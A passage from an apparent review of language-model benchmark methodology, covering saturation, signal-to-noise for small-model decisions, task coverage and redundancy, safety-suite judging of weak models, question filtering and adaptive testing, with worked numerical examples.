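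Larger models were closer to the human distribution, and the divergence fell during training. But all the models were much further from people than two groups of people were from each other. Models can therefore have room to improve on an old test by this measure after accuracy has stopped being informative. It is not clear that newer models have kept moving towards the human distribution. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that developers optimise models to predict the majority answer, especially when training them with rewards for checkable answers.

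### What later models score

Newer results make the old tests look less useful for ranking strong models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), from November, gives these accuracies:

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI (average of three rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |

DeepSeek's model ranks first on RTE and last on the other two tests. The best fine-tuned model of mid-2019 already scored 86.3% on RTE, so seven years of progress barely show in these figures. This may be partly because the study scored GPT-4o from the probabilities of its answer tokens, so the model could not reason in writing before answering.

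Fine-tuning complicates comparisons on ANLI too. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) fine-tuned two models on ANLI's training items and reports third-round scores of 43.2% for the larger BERT and 60.4% for DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. DeBERTa's score was within 10 points of that of the prompted 405-billion-parameter Llama.

HANS can still expose a weakness that MNLI misses. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92% to 93% on MNLI under one of the methods compared. On the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, they scored 42% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

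### Why hard tests give no signal on small models

When a harder test replaces an old one, small models may all score at chance. Many hard tests give credit only for a complete, correct answer, so they don't measure partial progress. Suppose a solution is 20 tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the model is much better but still succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds 12% of the time, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly.

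The probability a model gives to the correct answer shows this progress much earlier. Developers often measure it in bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. In the example, the negative logarithm falls from 1 bit per token to 0.51 and then to 0.15, so a developer can see both improvements.

Developers use small models to plan large ones. A developer with 25 possible training datasets cannot afford to train a large model on each, so it trains small models and picks the dataset that gives the best scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied which benchmarks make this method reliable. For every pair among 25 datasets, they checked whether small models (60 to 750 million parameters) trained on the two datasets ranked in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models trained on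 them. They call the share of pairs ranked in the same order "decision accuracy". Random guessing would give 50%.

They proposed that a benchmark works well for this purpose if the differences between models are large compared with the random movement of one model's score:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores

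signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

If 25 models score between 30% and 36%, and a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points across its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), the spread between models is 12 times the variation within one model. If the score varies by 3 points, the ratio is only 2, and much of the ranking is luck.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy and accounted for 63% of its variation. Signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. The researchers compared about 20 ways of measuring spread and kept the one that gave the highest correlation, so the correlation may be slightly overstated. That measure depends on the two most extreme models, so one outlier can raise the ratio. Calculating the ratio takes little extra compute because developers save checkpoints anyway.

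Switching to bits per byte improved both the ratio and the decisions on most benchmarks. The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how often 150-million-parameter models predicted how those models would rank. MATH is the set of competition problems, and MBPP is a set of basic programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
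|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |

With the usual scores, a developer choosing a dataset by GSM8K or MATH would have done about as well as chance. Scoring in bits per byte improved decision accuracy, but decision accuracy is calculated with the same measure for small and large models. The improvement therefore shows that a ranking in bits per byte carries over to larger models, which is not quite the same as predicting which of them will solve more problems. Bits per byte also made some forecasts worse. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's result on SQuAD, a reading test, switching to bits per byte raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

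They also found that a subset of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full set of 57 and gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher. They suspected that faulty questions were adding noise, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

### How the OLMo 3 team chose its tests

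The Allen Institute for AI applied these ideas when it built its OLMo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of tests. The team used the "Base Easy" set, which is scored in bits per byte, to make decisions based on models with fewer than about a billion parameters. They used the "Base Main" set, which has ordinary scores, to guide the final training runs. To decide where each set was useful, they tested models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 arithmetic operations.

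The OLMo team then calculated signal-to-noise ratios from 50 late checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and from ten outside models trained with similar amounts of computation. As a result, they dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, because models tended to switch between giving the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of a test's answers are "yes", such a switch moves the score by 20 points with no change in reading ability. BoolQ may still suit finished models, such as those that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested for consistency. The OLMo team kept CruxEval, which asks what a program will output or what input it received, but left it out of the coding average because its noise would have dominated that average. For other noisy tests, they used the full question sets instead of samples of 1,000.

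### Instructions that hide what a small model knows

The way testers ask a question can matter as much as its content. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an idea from research on children. A child who has the ability being tested may still fail because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands.

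Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in four areas, each time with a more demanding and a less demanding method. For grammar, for example, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences is more grammatical, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. For reasoning puzzles, they either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities of the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

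The less demanding method usually gave better results, but its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and, only just, grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for the reasoning puzzles. The Pythia models were an exception because the gap stayed roughly constant on several tasks. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because developers trained these models on far less text. In a separate check on one 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier in training.

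A test that requires skills besides the one it is meant to measure can exaggerate the difference between small and large models, because small models lose points both for lacking the measured skill and for failing the test's other demands. Such a test also breaks measurement invariance, meaning that its scores don't measure the same thing in small and large models. MMLU's lettered answer format had much the same effect before small models were trained on it.

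### Which test settings carry over to larger models

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, October 2026) compared hundreds of combinations of prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. It used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, and 80 tasks in those languages. A good combination had to give scores that rose steadily during training, stood clearly above chance and ranked the models in a stable order.

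The choice could reverse a conclusion. For six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, two reasonable combinations disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs (Kendall's τ = −0.6), and the dataset that looked best under one looked worst under the other.

Qian and colleagues then repeated the comparison on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five solved examples in the prompt still worked better than none, and several differently worded prompts still worked better than one, but other preferences weakened. The table shows how often each option beat its alternatives when everything else stayed the same.

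| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | 7- to 9-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Score by accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Model continues the question with the answer text | 76% | 61% |
| Model picks a lettered option | 20% | 38% |

The pattern fits Hu and Frank's results, since accuracy and lettered options demand more of a model. Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive because they had only three larger models, each trained on a different amount of text. Even these three are small compared with the leading models, so the study doesn't show which settings suit the leading ones. Qian and colleagues also warn that a combination can do well on all three of their criteria and still measure only a narrow ability.

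### Safety tests that small models are too weak to take

The same problem occurs in safety testing, where a poor answer can be mistaken for a partly safe one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, August 2026) ran five widely used test suites on 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. In most of the suites, another language model scores each response 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is unclear. Small models often produce irrelevant or meaningless text, which gets 0.5.

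On HarmBench, the judge marked 55% of responses from 16 models as unclear. On Simple Safety Tests, which consists of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, it marked 6% as unclear. When many responses are unclear, an average score is almost impossible to interpret. A model that answers every request with gibberish averages 0.5, and so does one that refuses half of the requests and gives harmful help with the rest.

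Shaik and colleagues therefore recalculated the rankings, scoring unclear responses differently or excluding them. A model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places out of 16 on HarmBench, compared with 0.75 places on Simple Safety Tests. The simpler test gives a steadier ranking, but its 100 prompts are too few to rule out harms that occur less than about 3% of the time.

Unclear responses were more common when the output was less fluent or strayed from the request, so the scores partly measured general ability. Within this group of models, parameter count did not reliably predict the rate of unclear responses (correlation −0.27, not statistically significant), but models trained to follow instructions had clearly fewer of them. The study had no human judges, so it does not show how many of the unclear responses were harmful.

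Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that were clear. This can rank a harmless model below a harmful one. A model that refuses half of the requests and answers the rest with gibberish gets an adjusted score of 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, while the model that gives harmful help half of the time keeps its score of 0.5. Their other recommendation, to report the share of unclear responses separately, avoids this problem.

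### Finding the range in which a test is useful

Every test has a range of ability over which it can tell models apart. Models below that range guess or fail to follow the instructions, and models above it get nearly everything right except faulty or disputed items. Both occur in the OLMo 3 team's results for 12 base models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. On a set of difficult programming problems, nine of the models scored below 5%. On a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, ten scored between 97.4% and 98.2%. GSM8K separated the 12 models, with scores from 27% to 91%.

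Test makers can extend the range of models a test can separate by making its difficulty adjustable. In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) do this for networks with only 1,000 to 100,000 parameters, which they say common language benchmarks cannot separate. One task is to repeat a sequence after a delay. On the easy setting, the best transformers and an older type of network called an echo state network made no errors. With longer sequences and delays, the echo state network got 70% wrong, while the transformers remained almost perfect.

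Whether a test is saturated therefore depends on who is using it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) regards a test as obsolete when most models score above 90%, but not when only the best two or three score about 95%. A company choosing a small model to run on a phone may still learn a lot from a test that the leading models have mastered, as *Watson & Holmes* (2026) points out about its own reasoning benchmark.

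To find the range of ability a test can measure, a user can run it on models weaker and stronger than those being compared, using the same prompts and scoring rule. The lower limit is where scores rise clearly above guessing. On a test with three possible answers and 1,200 items, guessing gives 33.3% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so a score below about 36% is no evidence of ability. Always giving the most common answer can beat random guessing, so the user should also check how often the model gives each answer.

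Near the upper limit, the best check is to read the strongest model's mistakes, as Madaan and colleagues did with their 40 MNLI items. If most are defensible answers to ambiguous questions, a higher score would mean little. Between the limits, the user can repeat the test with several wordings of the prompt and see whether scores differ more between models than between wordings. A new prompt format or scoring rule can move both limits, so the user needs to repeat these checks after changing either.

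## Broader task coverage as a remedy

A test can distinguish well between models and still cover very little of what they do. In each of GLUE's nine tasks, a model judges one short text or a pair of them. People use general-purpose models to write programs, summarise reports and answer medical questions, and a high GLUE score is weak evidence that a model can do any of these well. The obvious remedy is to add tasks, and benchmark makers have tried several ways of choosing them.

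### Collecting tasks and planning them

BIG-bench is a 2022 collection of 204 tasks contributed by researchers. The tasks cover subjects including linguistics, childhood development, biology, social bias and software (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*). This variety revealed that abilities grow in different ways. Scores rose steadily with model size on some tasks, such as answering factual questions, but on others, such as a modified form of arithmetic, they stayed low until models passed a certain size and then jumped. A suite with only one kind of task would have given a misleading forecast of what larger models could do.

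BIG-bench's contributors chose tasks that interested them, so the collection may not resemble what users ask of a model, as Ye and colleagues point out. It is also unclear how well its breadth has kept it useful, because Akhtar and colleagues left it out of the data for their study of saturation, although they commend it there.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a benchmark called HELM. To plan it, they mapped the possible uses of a language model as combinations of a task, a subject area and a language, and listed the qualities a user might want. They then chose a subset of uses that seemed broad, valuable and feasible to test. For each of 16 core uses, they tried to measure seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness, efficiency and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). They measured 98 of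 the 112 combinations of use and quality, and added 26 narrower tests of particular skills and risks.

HELM showed that there had been little basis for comparing models. Developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core uses, and two prominent models, Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no test in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96.0%. Their classification of uses also shows what HELM left out. It covered only English, for example, and had no question-answering test for neglected English dialects. They acknowledge that nobody can test every use.

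### A pool of questions that users can search

BIG-bench and HELM give every user the same tasks. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) combines the items of existing benchmarks into one pool that anyone can add to. When a user types a topic such as "immunology", the program retrieves related items and ranks the models on them.

The items have different scoring rules, and few models have answered every item. The program therefore turns the results on each item into a ranking and combines the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. This gives each language model a positive score γ. The chance that a model comes first is its score divided by the sum of all the models' scores, and the same rule then applies to second place among the remaining models. If models A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The program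 looks for the scores that make the observed rankings most likely.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether model rankings depend on topic by comparing the overall ranking with rankings on 40 topics and on randomly drawn items. They report Kendall's τ, which converts into the share of model pairs that change order.

| Items used | Pairs reversed, random items | Pairs reversed, items on one topic |
|---|---|---|
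| 100 | 11% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.5% |

A ranking by topic differs from the overall one by more than chance, though most pairs of models keep their order. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models specialise. But some of the difference may arise because the items on one topic come mostly from one or two of the original benchmarks and share a format that suits some models.

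The rankings also stayed close to those on the original leaderboards when the researchers removed 95% of the results. As they point out, this is a way to cut costs. It also means that most of the results are redundant for ranking.

### Questions written to fill a syllabus

A pool of old items still has gaps where nobody wrote a test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that uses language models to write new questions from textbooks. An expert picks the books, and each chapter counts as one competency. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds a chain of reasoning from the chapter's concepts, then writes a multiple-choice question that requires that chain. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the answer. The system produced 1,854 questions from 84 chapters on machine learning, corporate finance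 and personal finance, for $515. Experts found three wrong answers in a random sample of 202 questions.

Islam and colleagues measure coverage by normalised entropy,

*H* / ln *N* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of competencies and *p*ᵢ is the share of questions on competency *i*. It is 1 if the questions are spread evenly and 0 if they all concern one competency. They measure separability, a rough form of discriminative power, by how far the models' scores lie from their mean on average.

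| Subject and test | Questions | Coverage | Best model's error rate | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.68 | 76% | 5.6 points |
| Machine learning: MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.81 | 20% | 6.7 points |
| Machine learning: FLAME | 970 | 0.98 | 28% | 10.8 points |
| Personal finance: FinanceMath | 94 | 0.67 | 44% | 7.7 points |
| Personal finance: FLAME | 199 | 0.96 | 50% | 5.9 points |

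The coverage figures overstate FLAME's advantage, because a system that writes questions chapter by chapter will score close to 1 by design, while a very short test cannot score that high. With 50 competencies, for instance, a 21-question test would score only 0.78 even if every question covered a different competency.

Breadth also doesn't explain the better separation in machine learning. Islam and colleagues also generated easy and medium questions at first, but dropped them because they hardly distinguished between models. In personal finance, FLAME covers far more than FinanceMath but separates the models less.

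The wider coverage did provide a profile of each model that a developer could act on. For example, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did well in most areas of machine learning but was the worst of the open models on online and sequential learning. Results for single chapters are less reliable because a chapter has only about 22 questions on average, which gives a model that gets 80% right a standard error of 8.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the 12 models tested, may also each have an advantage on questions it helped produce.

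A test can cover many subjects while its overall score depends mostly on one. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology dominates ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Suppose 80% of a test is biology and the rest is split among four other sciences. A model that correctly answers 95% of the biology questions and 40% of the questions in each other subject scores 84%, beating a model that scores 80% in every subject. If all five subjects counted equally, the first model would score 51%.

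Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how evenly 36 models performed on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found no consistent relationship with size. Larger Qwen and Llama models were less even than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models were more even. Averages are more misleading when performance is uneven, so these results don't show that old averages generally become more misleading as models grow. The study also grouped the questions separately for each model, based on that model's predictions, so some of the differences may come from the grouping.

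### What a sample of tasks can show

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formal argument for breadth. They want researchers to stop asking how intelligent a model is and to measure its generality, which they define as its expected performance on a task drawn at random:

*E*(*M*) = 𝔼[*f*(*t*)], with *t* drawn from *Q*.

Here *f*(*t*) is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, and *Q* is the probability distribution over tasks. They claim that testing *n* tasks with *m* questions each gives an error of order 1/√(*nm*), which is √*n* times smaller than the error from one task with *m* questions.

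That rate is too good, because it leaves out the differences between tasks. A model may be excellent at translation and poor at chess problems, and further questions about translation won't reveal the second fact. For a finished model, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_B²/*n* + σ_W²/(*nm*)),

where σ_B² is the variance of its accuracy from task to task and σ_W² is the average variance of its scores on questions within a task. The proof by Dhar and colleagues does include a separate error of order 1/√*n* for the choice of tasks, but their final bound drops it without justification.

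If a model averages 60% over all tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, then the variance between tasks (σ_B²) is 0.04 and the average variance within a task (σ_W²) is 0.20. A tester who can run 25,000 questions could divide them among tasks in several ways.

| Tasks | Questions per task | Standard error | Standard error if only the total mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 20.0 points | 0.3 points |
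| 25 | 1,000 | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 100 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

The correction strengthens the case for breadth. If the error depended only on *nm*, one task with 25,000 questions would be as good as 250 tasks with 100 each, and there would be no reason to add tasks rather than questions.

Both formulas assume that the tester draws the tasks independently from *Q*, but none of the suites described above was built that way. Volunteers supplied BIG-bench's tasks, Liang and colleagues chose HELM's by judgement, and FLAME's tasks follow the contents pages of a few textbooks.

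If the suite's mix of tasks differs from the mix in *Q*, the score is biased, and adding tasks in the same proportions will not remove the bias. Suppose half of a company's requests concern programming, but only a tenth of the suite's tasks do. A model that gets right 90% of programming tasks and 60% of the others scores 63% on the suite and 75% on the company's requests. The gap stays at 12 points whether the suite has 20 tasks or 20,000. A company that knows its own mix can reweight the results, but there is no agreed mix for "language tasks in general."

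The tasks may also not be independent. Ten tasks adapted from the same dataset share its quirks, so a model that does unexpectedly well on one will tend to do well on the rest, and the error shrinks more slowly than the formula predicts. *Q* also changes when people find new uses for a model, so a sample of last year's uses may not represent this year's.

### Whether any finite collection can represent general ability

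*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* rejects broader task coverage as a remedy. It argues that any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context, so it cannot stand for general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that the answer "is not to add more rooms". World knowledge is open-ended, and GLUE's makers did not choose its tasks to map out the skills language understanding requires.

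A finite set of tasks could represent all language tasks if it were drawn at random, just as a poll of a thousand people can represent a country of fifty million. The stronger objection is that nobody has a list of all language tasks to draw from, and without one, the guarantee in *On the Measure of a Model* does not apply. HELM's map of uses partly addresses this by showing which uses have no test, but the people who made the map also chose which uses to include.

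The 2021 paper also repeats computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's warning about averaging results across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%. An average of the two doesn't show whether a model is accurate enough for either task. The paper recommends using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and suggests other methods for broader questions, such as audits, adversarial tests and close analysis of errors.

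Dhar and colleagues partly agree that an average is not enough, since two models can have the same mean when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure of generality, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes across difficulty levels. Oddly, by this measure a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is about 32 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. Their theorems, however, concern only the mean.

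### How much each extra task adds to a ranking

Models that do well on one task usually do well on others, so a new task often puts them in nearly the same order as the old ones did. To see how much this matters, put the models' scores on each of *k* tasks on a common scale with a variance of 1, and let ρ be the mean correlation between two tasks. The variance of a model's average score is then (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The average of *k*′ unrelated tasks would have a variance of 1/*k*′. Setting the two equal gives

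*k*′ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Tasks | Equivalent unrelated tasks, ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent unrelated tasks, ρ = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 1.22 |

If the correlation between tasks is 0.82, 200 tasks are equivalent to 1.2 unrelated ones. Adding more tasks can never raise this equivalent number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests, which would set the limit at 1.4.

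A low number is acceptable if the aim is to rank models by what the tasks have in common, because it means a few tasks are enough. At ρ = 0.82, the average of five tasks would have a correlation of 0.96 with the average of another five of the same kind. Using 200 tasks in each average would raise this to 0.999, but would take forty times as much compute if every task needs the same amount.

Ye and colleagues looked for small subsets of BIG-bench that could replace the full benchmark. They gathered about 56,000 results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation when they hid results at random, and 86% when they hid all of a model family's results on a set of tasks. Part of this accuracy comes from some tasks being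 hard for every model, which is easier to predict than where one model will be unusually weak.

They then asked which tasks a developer should run on a new family of models to predict its results on all the others. They had 313 tasks to choose from, counting subtasks separately. The best of 5,000 random sets of eight tasks predicted the rest about as well as the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard, and so did 16 tasks picked at random. Sets predicted best when their tasks differed from one another, which mattered more than how many tasks they contained.

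Only six model families were available, and three were versions of the same one, so a very different kind of model might not follow the pattern. Results for larger models were also harder to predict, which gives developers some reason to run more tasks on a large model than they would need for a small one.

Much newer tests show the same redundancy. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. They ran each model under two control programs, for 16 combinations in all. One shared factor explained most of the variation in scores. The researchers then picked benchmarks one at a time to add as much new information as possible. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already picked. Within a single benchmark, the ranking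 from three representative tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking.

These figures probably overstate the redundancy among leading models, because the eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. Results on benchmarks of specialised work, such as financial analysis and laboratory biology, were hard to predict from the other benchmarks, regardless of difficulty. Shi and colleagues conclude that test makers should look for distinct abilities before difficulty.

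But a benchmark can also be hard to predict because its scores are noisy. One of the benchmarks that the procedure singled out as informative, on writing programs that solve differential equations, had only five tasks. Luck has a large effect on a score from so few tasks, and that alone would lower its correlation with scores on other benchmarks.

### Why more varied tasks can make a ranking less stable

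Choosing tasks that differ avoids redundancy, but Zhang and Hardt found in 2024 that more diverse suites give less stable rankings. When tasks rank the models differently, small changes to the benchmark may alter the overall ranking.

Suppose a suite of five tasks ranks models by their average place. Model A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two, so A leads with an average place of 1.4 against 1.6. Then a third model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins and falls between B and A on the other two. A's average place drops to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. If A had won all five tasks, adding another model could not have put B ahead.

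Averaging raw scores avoids this reversal, but the result depends on how the tester scales and weights the tasks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that with Plackett–Luce scores, model A can rank above model B on each of two sets of items but below it when a tester combines the sets. They report that this caused no trouble in practice.

It is probably better to publish separate rankings for different kinds of task. If one model is better at some tasks and another is better at others, an unstable overall ranking accurately reflects that, and users should choose a model based on the tasks they care about. Zhang and Hardt's result is mainly a problem for leaderboards that must have a single winner.

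### Questions that every model answers alike

Redundancy also affects individual questions. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave twelve models a new test of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve were right on the same 143 questions and wrong on the same five, so those 148 questions did not distinguish the models. If each model had been right on a random 80% of the questions, which is close to their average, all twelve would have been right on only about 28.

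A question that *k* of the twelve models answer correctly separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 possible pairs, from 0 when the models all get it right or all get it wrong to 36 when they split evenly. The 134 questions that four to nine models answered correctly accounted for 68.9% of all separations. Pall concludes that covering a subject and distinguishing between models are "different objectives", and that the time experts spend on questions every competent model can answer does little to distinguish between models.

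Those questions are still useful to a bank that wants to know whether a model can read a regulation. For that purpose, it is encouraging that every model answers the same 143 questions correctly. It is less certain how much of the subject the questions represent, because Pall collected 192 documents from India's securities regulator and its central bank but drew the questions from only 34 of them, with 63 coming from a single document.

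A question that separates models may still fail to measure what it should. The counts above come from strict matching against a reference answer, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Under this rule, a DeepSeek model came last, with 99 errors outside the yes-or-no questions, but a small language model acting as a judge accepted 93 of those 99 answers. Although the judge also makes mistakes, many of the questions the DeepSeek model was marked wrong on may have measured its style of answering more than its understanding of regulation.

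### Looking for particular failures

The redundancy formula describes differences between models, so it gives little information about what a given model will get wrong. A task that every model fails adds nothing to the ranking, but that failure could be the most important result in the suite.

A model can score much worse on a task than its score on a closely correlated task would predict. Suppose scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.82, and scores on the second vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. Predicting a model's second score from its first then gives a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.82²), or 8.6 points. A model could do 15 points worse than predicted, and nobody would know without running the second task. A hospital that wants to use a model for discharge letters should therefore test it on discharge letters, even if that test would rank the leading models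 in the same order as MMLU.

A test that aims for broad coverage is harder to keep small than one that only ranks models, because the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of unrelated kinds of task. Testers can't cover everything, so they have to decide which failures would matter most.

Broader task coverage mainly addresses the complaint that old benchmarks lack validity, and only for claims about a range of tasks. Results from many different tasks support such a claim better than results from GLUE's nine, provided the claim stays within the range they cover. Breadth does not make the individual tasks valid. For instance, if a hundred tasks all use lettered options, practice with that format can raise the score on every one.

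Broader task coverage does much less to distinguish between models. A new task helps to rank models only if it measures something the existing tasks miss, as some of the specialised agent benchmarks seem to. Otherwise it confirms the existing ranking. Shi and colleagues found that leading models scored above 90% on 13 of their 54 benchmarks. Adding more tasks that easy would broaden a suite without separating the best models.

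## Harder questions, adaptive testing and common scales as remedies

To separate models that get more than 90% of a suite right, a test maker needs questions that some of those models fail. Some ways of getting such questions distort the comparison.

### Making questions harder or newer

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes two easy ways to make a test harder. One is to bundle simple questions, for example by setting ten additions and giving credit only if all are right. A model that gets each sum right 97% of the time, with independent errors, passes 74% of such bundles. The other is to add wrong options to a multiple-choice question. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Both changes lower scores without requiring more knowledge or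 reasoning.

Many hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, instead keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This filter raises the share of wrong answer keys and is unfair to the models used in it. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the test maker keeps the 200 that A gets wrong. A then scores zero on the finished test. B scores 80% if its errors are unrelated to A's, and 50% if it shares half of A's errors. The test therefore puts two equally good models 50 to 80 points apart. A later model from A's developer may also be underrated, because it probably learned from similar data and shares more of A's errors than a rival's model does.

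Chance can also make a filtered test misleading. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a question once and pass it the next time. In the extreme case, model A has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and failed the 200 that the filter kept only through bad luck. On a second attempt it would get about 160 right, and its score would rise from 0% to 80% although the model had not changed. Test makers can reduce these problems if they filter with models from several developers, run each model more than once and leave those models out of the ranking.

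Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions gives developers less time to train on them, but makes scores from different editions hard to compare. If the best score rises from 70% to 75%, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. To find out, test makers can repeat some questions in both editions, though models may have memorised those. Test makers can also run an unchanged older model on both editions. If its score rises by 5 points too, the new edition is probably easier.

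### Choosing questions to suit each model

A hard test wastes questions on weak models, and an easy test wastes them on strong ones. Adaptive testing, which some computerised exams already use, gives each test-taker questions at about the right level. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks from the published results of 102 models, using the two-parameter form of item response theory. A new model then goes through a loop:

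1. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. It calculates how much information each unused question would add at that ability, and asks the most informative one.
3. It marks the answer and updates the estimate.
4. It stops after a set number of questions, or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

Suppose every question has a discrimination of 1.5, and the program starts by assuming abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first question has a difficulty of 0. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.49, so the next question has a difficulty of about 0.5. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.87, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.13.

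Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each model's training. They compared it with accuracy on randomly chosen questions. In the table below, rank error is the average difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to test the same ability. Movement is roughly the total distance a score moves up and down during training, divided by its net change. Lower values are better for both.

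| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Movement, random | Movement, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

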